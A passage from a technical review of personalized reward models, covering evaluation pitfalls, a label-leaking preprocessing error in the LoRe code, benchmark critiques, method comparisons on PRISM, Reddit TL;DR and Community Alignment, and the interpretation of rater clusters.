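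Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole conversation turns in Community Alignment and whole prompts in their simulated data. Holding out whole conversations is safer, because the context for a later turn usually includes the earlier conversation and the response the person picked. If many people judged the same held-out prompt, all of their judgments of it must be excluded from the training set, or the model can learn the popular answer from the other raters.

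Accuracy should be reported separately for raters whose choices were used in training and raters whose choices were not. The reward model in PEBS had a pairwise accuracy of 68.3% in the calibration tests on PRISM, but it had trained on choices from most of the 1,394 raters in those tests. Raj reports 64.0% on 278 raters who were not in the training data. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the lower figure is the better estimate of the model's accuracy on new raters.

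The choice of which raters to leave out also matters. Bose et al. and Cai et al. both dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations, about 200 of the 1,500. These participants are the hardest to personalize for. On Reddit TL;DR, both papers kept 40 labelers and split them into 20 seen and 20 unseen. Bose et al. computed their error margins from 20 random splits of the same people, so the margins measure how much the result depends on the split, not how much it would change with 40 new labelers.

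A random split can also make the test raters more similar to the training raters than new users would be. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on new pairs from raters with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these raters came from a second wave of recruitment, and the models seem to have memorized features of that group. Training on one wave and testing on the other would be harder, and more realistic for a chatbot that keeps gaining users.

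A paper can average accuracy over labels or over raters. Suppose one rater has 200 test pairs and nine others have 10 each. If a model is right 70% of the time for the first rater and 50% for the others, its accuracy is 64% over labels but 52% over raters. Annotator heads beat majority-vote training on one of these averages and lost on the other, so a paper should report both.

### What to compare the model with

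The gain from personalization is not very informative unless the pooled model has the same training data, backbone and tuning as the personalized one. A ready-made reward model is too weak a baseline, because any model trained on the new dataset can beat it by learning the raters' general preferences. For instance, RBD's lead over a ready-made model came entirely from the part that all raters share.

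Random variation between training runs can be larger than the effect under study. When Eldagla and colleagues tuned RBD, changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 points, while changing the penalty strength moved it by about 0.1, so they gave every configuration the same starting values.

Another test is to score each rater's test pairs with a different rater's parameters. If these predict just as well as the rater's own, the parameters contain nothing specific to the rater. Eldagla and colleagues treat the difference between a rater's own parameters and another rater's as the gain from personalization, but this difference can be much larger than the gain over a pooled model. In the earlier example of ten raters, a rater's own parameters predict correctly 90% of the time and the pooled model 66%. A random other rater's parameters predict correctly only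 53% of the time, because they often come from someone with the opposite taste. The gain is therefore 37 points over another rater's parameters and 24 points over the pooled model.

The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about whether personalization works. If a rater's own parameters score 62%, another rater's parameters score 55% and the pooled model scores 64%, the rater's own parameters contain information about the rater but are too noisy to be worth using.

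Shortcuts in the data are harder to exclude. The opening responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that which model wrote a response was the strongest predictor of how well their reward models performed. A rater's vector could encode a liking for one language model's style instead of the rater's values. In later turns, both responses come from the same language model, so separate results for opening and later turns would show how much of the accuracy depends on style differences between language models.

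Adapting a reward model to one rater can also damage it in ways that the rater's own test pairs don't measure. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing reward model on individual raters' choices and then retested it on RewardBench. Its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% after training on simulated raters with sharply opposed preferences, but barely changed after training on Reddit TL;DR's human labels.

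### The LoRe preprocessing error

In April 2025, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM for both seen and unseen raters, even though each rater had supplied fewer than four training examples on average. A pooled model scored 64.0% for seen raters and 61.0% for unseen raters.

Eldagla and colleagues later reported an error in the code released with the paper. The code saved each chosen response as a string and each rejected response as a list. When these were converted into input for the language model, the rejected response kept the list's brackets, quotation marks and commas, while the chosen one had none of these. A model could therefore identify the chosen response in every pair from the punctuation, in both the training and test sets. All the shared rewards converged on the one direction that detects this formatting.

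Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and, from a total of 12,999 turns, discarded the 151 that had no rejected response. Held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as that of the ready-made reward model that supplied the backbone.

They found a second error. The code was supposed to extract the ready-made model's scoring layer, both as a baseline and as an anchor for the shared rewards, but it loaded the model without that layer and used a column from an internal layer instead. The published paper's objective does not include the anchor, so this error probably matters more for the baseline than for the method.

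The fall from 98% to 59% shows how badly the error affected the released code, but not how much the error inflated the published 71%. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the discrepancy with the published accuracies to the formatting error, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team. That appears to be the only public account of the team's response, and Eldagla and colleagues' rerun is the nearest thing to a corrected result.

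This explanation doesn't account for the published pooled baseline's overall score of only 62.5%. That baseline was a linear layer on the same kind of embeddings, so it should have detected the brackets just as easily. Perhaps the baselines used differently processed data, or the published results came from another version of the code. Either way, the 71% can't be used as evidence that personalization works on PRISM.

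The error may also affect later comparisons. Lee and colleagues include LoRe among their baselines and test on PRISM. Cai and colleagues follow earlier work in filtering and splitting PRISM and Reddit TL;DR, and their numbers of raters and labels are almost the same as LoRe's. They could have used the same split without the faulty preprocessing. Their accuracy on PRISM is 64.9%, far below 98%, but LoRe's published accuracy was also far below 98%, so a moderate score doesn't prove that the data were clean. Anyone who built on the released code should check how it formatted the responses.

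### Checks with a known answer

Scrambling the labels is an easy way to find such errors. If a researcher randomly swaps the chosen and rejected responses in the raw data and then runs the whole procedure, accuracy on new pairs should be 50%. With LoRe's released code, it would have stayed near 98%, because the code would have put brackets around whichever response was labeled rejected in the scrambled data. The scrambling has to come before the formatting, because scrambling afterward would break the link between brackets and labels, and the check would miss the error.

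Using another rater's parameters would have raised suspicion too, since everyone's weights would have been equally good at detecting brackets.

When a method finds no individual tastes, either there are none or the method can't detect them. Planting a known taste in the data helps to tell which. Eldagla and colleagues did this with the real responses in PRISM. They chose a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it, and divided the raters into two groups. They then shifted the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings along the direction for one group and against it for the other. A pooled model can't represent both groups, so a method for individuals should clearly beat it if the method works with this amount of data.

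RBD passed this test, but the weakest signal reported was half as large as the typical difference between two real responses. A real taste could be much weaker or take a form that no single direction captures. Repeating the test with progressively weaker signals would show where the method starts to fail. A null result would then at least put an upper limit on how strong the missed tastes could be.

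### Small test sets

Individual accuracies on PRISM are very noisy. In Eldagla and colleagues' test, the median rater had 15 test pairs. If a model's true accuracy for a rater is p and the test has n independent pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.64 and n = 15, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 15) = 0.124, or about 12 points. If the model is right 64% of the time for a rater, its measured accuracy for that rater could easily be 50% or 80%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 92 pairs.

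This makes results for the "worst tenth" of raters easy to misread. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 64% for every rater, and each rater has 15 test pairs. The model will predict six or fewer pairs correctly for about 5% of raters, and seven for some others. By chance alone, the lowest-scoring tenth of raters will average 42% and the highest-scoring tenth will average 84%.

One remedy is to pick the worst tenth of raters using half of each rater's test pairs, then measure their accuracy on the other half. In this example, their accuracy would return to 64%. Another is to subtract the sampling variance from the variance of measured accuracies, as empirical Bayes does. If measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points across raters and chance accounts for 12.4, the standard deviation of true accuracies is √(15² − 12.4²), or about 8 points.

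Gains for individual raters are just as uncertain. If the personalized and pooled models disagree on three of a rater's 15 pairs, the measured gain can only be −20, −7, +7 or +20 points. With so few pairs per rater, the share of raters who appear to benefit is nearly meaningless.

Accuracy averaged over all raters can be estimated far more precisely than accuracy for a single rater. The PRISM test had 15,754 pairs from 1,029 raters. If two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points. It's somewhat larger in practice because pairs from the same rater or turn are not independent. Resampling whole raters instead of single pairs accounts for this. A test of this size can detect an average gain of about one percentage point, but it can't identify which raters' predictions improved.

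### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response the model scores higher. Calibration measures whether the model's probabilities are right. Of the choices it predicts with 70% confidence, about 70% should turn out as predicted.

Suppose two models are both right on 64% of pairs, but one always gives its favored response a 64% chance and the other always gives it 90%. Their accuracy is the same, but the log loss per comparison is 0.65 for the first and 0.90 for the second, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every response a 50% chance. Overconfidence is a particular risk when there are few labels per rater, because the best-fitting weights can then be extremely large.

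PEBS improved the predicted ratings and the Bradley–Terry loss without changing accuracy. Papers should report both accuracy and loss, because a method can improve one and leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

A pooled model can also be perfectly calibrated on average but wrong for every rater, as the 66% prediction was for the ten raters. Fifteen pairs are too few to check each rater's calibration, but the average loss reveals the problem because it falls when the model is given the rater's identity.

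### How consistent are the raters?

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each rater's own choices. Estimating that consistency for human raters requires repeated judgments.

Suppose a rater picks the response they usually prefer with probability c, and the two occasions are independent. The rater gives the same answer twice with probability

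a = c² + (1 − c)².

The best possible model always predicts the usual preference, so its accuracy is c. Solving for c gives

c = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

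| First judgment | Pairs repeated | Same response preferred again | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The formula assumes that every pair in a row is equally hard. Suppose instead that a rater is certain about half the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The rater then repeats 75% of their choices, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%, but no model can predict more than 75% of the choices correctly. Differences in difficulty lower the ceiling, but never below the rate of agreement, because a model that repeated the rater's first answers would be right that often. The ceiling is therefore between 74% and 85% for strong preferences and between 59% and 71% for slight ones.

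Sampling error makes these ranges wider. With 46 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 73.9% runs from about 60% to 84%. For slight preferences it runs from 41% to 75%, which includes the 50% expected from coin tossing. Participants could also answer "about the same", and if they did so the second time, the pair presumably counted as a disagreement. The two-way formula would then underestimate people's consistency. Memory has the opposite effect, since people may repeat their first answer only because they remember it.

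The researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with strong preferences, because slight preferences were so unstable. That's a sensible choice, but it raises the maximum accuracy a model can achieve, so the result isn't comparable with accuracy on all of a rater's choices.

A noise ceiling also doesn't show how much of the gap needs personalization, since a better pooled model might close part of it. Where several people labeled the same pairs, the majority vote roughly estimates how well a perfect pooled model could do. Dong and colleagues found that the majority vote matched 81–87% of the choices of each of the five busiest Reddit TL;DR labelers. They guess that human consistency is at most 90%, which would leave 3 to 9 points for personalization. The 81–87% probably overestimates how well a pooled model could do, because the vote appears to include the rater's own label.

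Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many ratings reflect preferences at all. They looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or nearly the same content, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where they had to use a looser definition of similar prompts, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

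They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. A few raters with many consistent repeats may lower the overall rate, or the median may include only raters with at least one inconsistency. Whether the typical rater is routinely inconsistent depends on which explanation is correct.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, response and language model were identical. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion. In another 32%, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

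These findings don't directly give an upper limit on pairwise accuracy. PRISM participants rated opening responses side by side, so the same greeting might deserve 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to better ones. Also, if a person's ratings of both responses shift by the same amount, the choice between them stays the same.

For a test of individual predictions, it's better to keep all raters and report accuracy separately for more and less consistent ones. In PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward permissive judgments. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whatever the prompts are, so part of the link between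 consistency and higher harm ratings may come from the scale. Removing inconsistent raters before training or testing could then remove lenient people rather than careless ones.

### What Personalized RewardBench measures

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids noisy choices by constructing the response pairs. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The benchmark counts the first as the user's choice, although the user never saw either response, so its labels are closer to simulated preferences than to human ones.

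By default, the benchmark gives the reward model no information about the user. The best score in any of its three subject areas was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. Because the model doesn't see the user's history, this score measures how often the response that suits the user also seems better in general, not how well the model predicts individuals.

The two responses in each pair differ in general quality, although Ma and colleagues describe them as differing only in how well they suit the user. Human annotators rated the chosen responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. The gaps for accuracy were smaller, but the ratings favored the chosen response in every subject area. Classifiers that used only style, such as how often each response used common function words, picked the chosen response 61–65% of the time. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing,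 but the paper treats it as evidence against shortcuts.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 98–99% when given the user's list of points. This shows that the pairs are unambiguous, since the same list determined how the responses were written. The score isn't a noise ceiling, because it doesn't measure how consistently the users would choose.

A more relevant test is to give the same model the user's past questions and measure how much its accuracy changes. Adding the raw history made the predictions of ready-made reward models worse. Among personalized models fine-tuned on Llama-3.1-8B, it improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, usually by a few points. However, as the paper describes it, the Bradley–Terry model "without" a profile still receives some user context, so not all of these comparisons isolate the effect of the history. Supplying another user's history would be a useful control.

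The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test how well a model learns from a rater's choices. Ma and colleagues therefore had to adapt some of the methods. For PAL, they replaced each rater's learned weights with a network that predicts weights from the user's past posts, so the benchmark's result for PAL doesn't test the original method.

They also argue that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model will improve a chatbot. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the responses each one helped a small language model produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it guided training. Two older personalized benchmarks had correlations of 0.03 to 0.14. Six models are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy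 came second in both practical tests.

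## How well do current models predict individual raters?

Most personalized reward models score within about two percentage points of a pooled model on choices made by people, and several score below it. On simulated raters, the gains over a pooled model are often many times larger.

### One comparison on the same data

Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) and five other personalized methods on human choices from 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 Reddit TL;DR labelers. Half of the raters were seen and half unseen. Most of the models get their text features from Skywork-Reward V1, a public reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The other methods include group preference optimization (GPO), in which a transformer reads the vectors of a rater's past comparisons and predicts the next choice, and SynthesizeMe, in which a language model writes a description of the rater.

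The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over seen and unseen raters. The two TL;DR columns differ in the number of labels per seen rater.

| Model | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 labels | TL;DR, 150 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1, no further training | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Pooled | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| PAL | 61.5 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
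| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| MRM on Skywork V1 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| MRM on Skywork V2 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

(PAL's 64.5% is probably a misprint, since the paper gives 65.8% for seen raters and 65.9% for unseen ones.)

The last row has no fair baseline, because nobody trained a pooled model on Skywork V2. Before further training, V2 was already 0.8 points more accurate than V1 on PRISM and 1.8 points more accurate on TL;DR. With V1 features, MRM beat the pooled model by 0.5 points on PRISM and by 1.0 and 1.2 points on TL;DR. The paper marks only the V2 version's lead as statistically significant. For comparison, a pooled model trained on PRISM beat the ready-made one by 4.9 points.

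Even the half-point difference may not come from personalization, because MRM also differs from the pooled model in its network and training procedure. The comparison omits a good control, MRM with its starting weights left unadapted, which is a pooled model trained in the same way.

On PRISM, LoRe and the version of MRM that fits each rater's weights separately (63.1%) both did worse than the pooled model. With so few comparisons per person, the noise from separate fitting seems to outweigh its benefit. On TL;DR, where even unseen raters supplied 50 labels, LoRe was half a point ahead.

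### Switching off the personal part

RBD allows a cleaner test because setting every rater's deviation to zero turns it into a pooled model without changing anything else. Eldagla and colleagues reported results for 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, each with at least 50 pairs and a median of 225. They used frozen features from a Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B.

The ready-made Skywork model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices and RBD about 67.0%. The whole gain came from the direction that all raters share. Adding the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. (One sentence in the paper implies the opposite sign, but the change is indistinguishable from zero either way.)

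LoRe scored 3.2 points below the ready-made model on the same data. It got 99.5% of its training pairs right but only about 61% of the test pairs, so it had mostly memorized the training data. In Cai and colleagues' test on PRISM, LoRe scored 3.5 points above the ready-made model. The datasets differ, but such a large difference in results suggests that regularization and when training stops can matter far more than whether a model is personalized.

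RBD's main analysis penalized personal deviations heavily, which could have hidden real differences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated it with nine penalty strengths, including zero, and found no gain at any of them. They also found no gain for the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

For unseen raters, they trained on 140 people and fitted only the personal deviation for each of the other 60:

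| Pairs from new rater | Shared direction only | With personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The margins are standard deviations over three runs. Using a personal deviation never predicted a new rater's preferences better than using the population's reward, which beat the off-the-shelf model by 2.9 points on raters who were not in its training data.

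The PRISM result is based on a different comparison. On that dataset, the shared direction scored 63.3% and the ready-made model scored 59.0%. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, scoring a rater's pairs with another rater's parameters made almost no difference.

### What the null result leaves open

RBD can find individual tastes when they are strong. With 60 simulated raters who often had opposite preferences, using a separate direction for each rater scored 91%, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed tastes in PRISM's response embeddings, with 15 pairs per rater, test accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Fifteen pairs per rater are therefore enough to detect a strong, simple taste.

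Both tests place the taste in the embedding space, so a linear method is bound to be able to detect it. They can't show whether the embeddings capture what real people disagree about. The paper concludes only that RBD found no useful personal signal with these features and data.

Each choice gives three pairs, so even the raters with over 200 pairs may have made as few as 67 choices. Two fifths of the conversation turns were held out for validation and testing, which leaves roughly 40 of those 67 choices for learning a person's taste.

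With no penalty, accuracy fell by only 0.12 points. This is slightly suspicious, because eight free weights per rater should have fitted some noise and hurt accuracy more, as they did for new raters. Training may have stopped before the personal deviations had grown much, in which case the sweep over penalties was a weaker test than it appears.

The Community Alignment analysis covers only English data, which may exclude some of the cultural differences the dataset was built to record. RBD gives each person one fixed set of weights, so it can't represent someone who wants brief answers about code and long ones about travel unless the features already combine length with topic.

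### Where personalization did help

Three other studies report gains over a pooled model. The table shows the most accurate personalized model in each test, and the SynthesizeMe results are for the 70-billion-parameter version.

| Study | Raters | Data | Pooled | Personalized | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Human | PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% | 1.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Human | TL;DR, 150 labels | 60.9% | 62.9% | 2.0 |
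| *SynthesizeMe!* | Human | PRISM | 63.5% | 64.0% | 0.5 |
| *SynthesizeMe!* | Human | Chatbot Arena | 71.5% | 72.2% | 0.7 |
| Dong and colleagues | Human | TL;DR, five labelers | 64% | 68% | 4 |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated | PersonalLLM, most diverse | 90.4% | 95.3% | 4.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | Simulated | PersonalLLM | 74% | 88% | 14 |
| Dong and colleagues | Simulated | P-SOUPS | 49% | 86% | 37 |

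The studies chose different raters and pairs, so only the gains are worth comparing between rows, and even those only roughly.

The gains of Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) on human data also held for unseen raters, at 1.4 points on PRISM and 2.0 on TL;DR, but they may not come from personalization. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's discounted loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model, although every rater still had personal weights. Removing the term that keeps the shared Gaussians apart had the same effect. The experiments lack a control that keeps the discounted loss and the separation term but uses the same weights for every rater.

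Two other results suggest the same thing. On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest (1.9 points) when each new rater had supplied only one comparison, which can reveal very little about a person. And on TL;DR, the pooled model was badly overconfident. With 100 labels per seen rater, its log loss was 0.76, while VRF's was 0.69, the same as assigning 50% to each option. Some of VRF's advantage may come from overfitting less. On PRISM, though, VRF improved log loss substantially, from 0.69 to 0.63.

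Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, most of them built on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. Their simulated P-SOUPS raters have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. On 98% of the pairs, at least 30% of these raters opposed the majority, so a pooled model can only guess on those pairs. The five busiest TL;DR labelers had any disagreement on only 49% of pairs.

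The reward-model version of P-RLHF, which learns a vector per rater, did best on those five people. It scored 68%, four points above the pooled model but only three above a ready-made reward model with no training on TL;DR. A separate model for each labeler scored 62%, and VPL tied with the pooled model at 64%. The paper gives no error margins. These results are still some of the better evidence for individual tastes in human data, because each of these labelers supplied thousands of labels.

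Average accuracy can hide differences between raters. One simulated PersonalLLM rater usually disagreed with the majority, and the pooled model predicted only 35% of that rater's choices. P-RLHF's reward model predicted 57% and a separate model 71%, even though P-RLHF was more accurate on average. With 30 labels from each new simulated rater, GPO reached 83% accuracy, compared with 74% for the pooled model. Dong and colleagues did not repeat this test with human raters.

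### Descriptions written by a language model

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* represents each rater with text in a prompt instead of a learned vector. A language model generates a possible reason for each of the rater's choices, and the method keeps the reasoning that best predicts the rater's other choices. The language model then turns this reasoning into a short description of the rater. The method adds this description and a few of the rater's past choices to the prompt of a language model that judges new pairs.

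The test used raters from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and kept only pairs on which five AI judges disagreed strongly. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. The gain came from the examples, since descriptions alone slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets and adding them to the examples didn't raise it further.

Fine-tuned pooled models did better than any of these prompts, at 68–71% on Chatbot Arena and 62–64% on PRISM. Adding the descriptions to a fine-tuned model helped in three of six configurations, always by less than the margin of error. A likely explanation is that a rater's examples also provide an untrained judge with information about what people in the dataset generally like, which a fine-tuned model has already learned. Giving the judge another rater's examples would test this.

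P-GenRM, which also uses raters' past choices, has the largest lead on these data. It beats a pooled model on PRISM by nearly five points, or by two when it writes only one evaluation. Part of the lead may come from writing out its reasoning before scoring, which the pooled model doesn't do.

### Predicting named raters in LeWiDi-2025

Models have done better at predicting the labels people give to single texts. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes a 2025 competition in which one task was to predict the label a particular person had given. The four datasets of human labels covered sarcasm (rated from 1 to 6), irony in nine languages (yes or no), how close two questions are in meaning (−5 to 5), and whether one sentence follows from another.

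For the two rating scales, the error is the distance between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the length of the scale. For example, predicting 2 when the rater gave 4 on the sarcasm scale gives an error of 2/5 = 0.4. For the other two datasets, the error is the share of yes-or-no decisions that the system got wrong. In the inference data, each possible label counts as one decision, since a rater could choose several.

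| Data | Raters | Random guess | Most common label | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.497 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, fine-tuned a language model on each dataset and then put as many of the person's past labels in the prompt as would fit. Its average error on sarcasm was about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for always predicting the most common rating. On irony, it was the only system that did significantly better than always predicting the most common label, and the difference was less than three points.

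The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4o ten of each person's past labels and did no fine-tuning. Choosing examples similar to the new text worked about as well as choosing examples that matched the person's usual mix of labels. The third system, twinhter, trained a small BERT model on pairs of text and rater, and won on both datasets with four raters. Those datasets include the raters' written explanations, which all three systems used. If twinhter's input included explanations of the labels it was predicting, its large lead means much less, because such explanations would nearly reveal the labels.

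Raters' past labels helped Opt-ICL more than their demographic details, which had a negligible effect. But a smaller RoBERTa model improved when given raters' nationality and ethnicity.

These results don't show how much personalization helps, because neither baseline reads the text. The right comparison would be a model trained on everyone's labels without rater identities. Some of the success also comes from learning how each rater uses the scale, which plays no part in pairwise comparisons. One paraphrase rater chose 0 far more often than the others, and Ignatev and colleagues found that their models reproduced this habit. Every test rater had also appeared in training, so the competition didn't test predictions for new raters.

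### Why are the gains on human comparisons so small?

The simplest explanation is too few labels, and on PRISM that may be sufficient. In Dong and colleagues' TL;DR test, P-RLHF's reward model was two points behind the pooled model with 1,000 training comparisons, six ahead with 10,000 and four ahead with 35,000. In the *SynthesizeMe!* experiments, the judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice, but only the more active users could be included at the higher counts, which makes the trend less reliable. Community Alignment is the main evidence against this explanation, but it is weaker than the 200 pairs suggest because there were only roughly 40 training choices per person.

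Noisy choices shrink gains but can't remove them. Suppose a model predicts a rater's usual preference with accuracy a, and the rater departs from it at random with probability e. Measured accuracy is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a,

so any gain is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The noise ceiling of 74–85% for strong preferences implies that e is between 0.15 and 0.26. A ten-point gain in predicting usual preferences would then appear as five to seven points, which is still easy to detect. Noise does more damage during training, where it multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)², or two to four. It therefore makes the shortage of labels considerably worse.

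Shared tastes clearly limit the gain in some datasets. As Lee and colleagues made their simulated PersonalLLM raters more alike, VRF's lead over the pooled model fell from 4.9 points to 4.0 and then 1.9. TL;DR's labelers were trained to agree, so large gains there would be surprising. The evidence is thinner for Community Alignment. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 of its raters into random halves, a shared direction learned from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction (67.0% and 67.2%). This shows that the average taste is stable, but not that individuals agree, because two random halves of a population whose tastes were divided 70–30 would also have nearly the same average.

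RBD may have found nothing because its features were unsuitable. Its frozen backbone came from a pooled reward model, whose training did not reward preserving distinctions that cancel out across raters. VRF and P-RLHF's reward model updated the language model during training, and both showed larger gains on human data, although they differ from RBD in many other ways. Backbone size alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since replacing VRF's 0.6-billion-parameter backbone with an 8-billion-parameter one added only 0.7 points on PRISM. The most useful next experiment would be to run RBD's on/off test on Community Alignment with a backbone trained on rater identities.

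Differences between prompts matter mostly on PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts and had about six conversations each. Several of a person's comparisons therefore often concern the same topic, and a model may learn what someone wants from a discussion of abortion and then have to predict what they want from a recipe. In Community Alignment, many people judged the same prompts, so differences between prompts can't fully explain the null result there. Shared prompts make it easier to compare people, but a model can distinguish a person's lasting taste from a reaction to one subject only if that person has made choices on enough different topics.

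## What do the learned vectors show about groups of raters and their values?

Researchers use rater vectors to describe people as well as to predict their choices. They plot the vectors, look for clusters, and name the clusters or directions. These interpretations call for caution because the gains on human comparisons are small, and a vector that barely improves predictions is unlikely to contain much reliable information about a person's values.

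A cluster is good evidence of a group with shared values if it passes three tests. It should reappear when the researcher changes the random seed or uses a different part of the data. It should improve predictions of its members' held-out choices. It should also match something measured independently, such as its members' survey answers.

### Clusters of labeling habits

K-means, a common clustering algorithm, divides raters into as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the data contain none. Researchers often use the silhouette score to choose the number. A rater's score is 1 − a/b when a is smaller than b, where a is the rater's average distance from the others in the same cluster and b is the average distance from raters in the nearest other cluster. A fairly high average score is weak evidence that there are distinct types of rater. If raters are spread evenly along a line and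 k-means cuts the line in half, their average score is 0.63, although there are no groups.

Even real clusters may reflect how people use labels rather than their values. Deng and colleagues found five clusters of human raters with differing demographics, but they clustered annotation embeddings, which depend only on how often a rater used each label. The demographic differences could simply mean that one age group chooses moderate labels more often than another.

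AART's vectors have a related problem. If four of five raters agree on a text, the contrastive loss pulls those four together and pushes the fifth away from all of them. Over many texts, raters who usually side with the majority end up close together, and the others move away from them, whatever their reasons for disagreeing. Mokhberian and colleagues added artificial raters to their data and found that closeness to the majority did shape the vectors.

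Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, clustered the human raters of EXIST 2024, a set of English and Spanish tweets labeled as sexist or not. They used three features: how often a rater said yes, how often the rater agreed with the majority, and how evenly the rater's labels were divided between yes and no. The English clusters were as follows:

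| Cluster | Raters | Labeled as sexist | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 21.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 224 | 43.8% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 49 | 63.5% | 72.4% |

The third feature can be calculated from the first, so the clusters depend only on how readily a rater calls a tweet sexist and how often the rater sides with the majority. Two raters who object to completely different tweets can therefore be put in the same cluster.

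The silhouette score was highest with three clusters in English, at 0.43. In Spanish it was highest with two, but Mohammadi and colleagues used three because two would have grouped people who said yes to 7% of tweets with people who said yes to 89%. The Spanish clusters also depended heavily on the choice of features. Removing the yes rate produced clusters that had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.14 with the original ones, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The paper reports no test of whether the clusters recur across random seeds or subsets of the data.

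Each group of six raters labeled its own set of about 57 tweets, so a rater's yes rate depends partly on which tweets they received. If the tweets were assigned at random, this would give the yes rate a standard error of about 6.5 points. That is too little to explain the 20-point gaps between clusters, but enough to put some raters in the wrong cluster.

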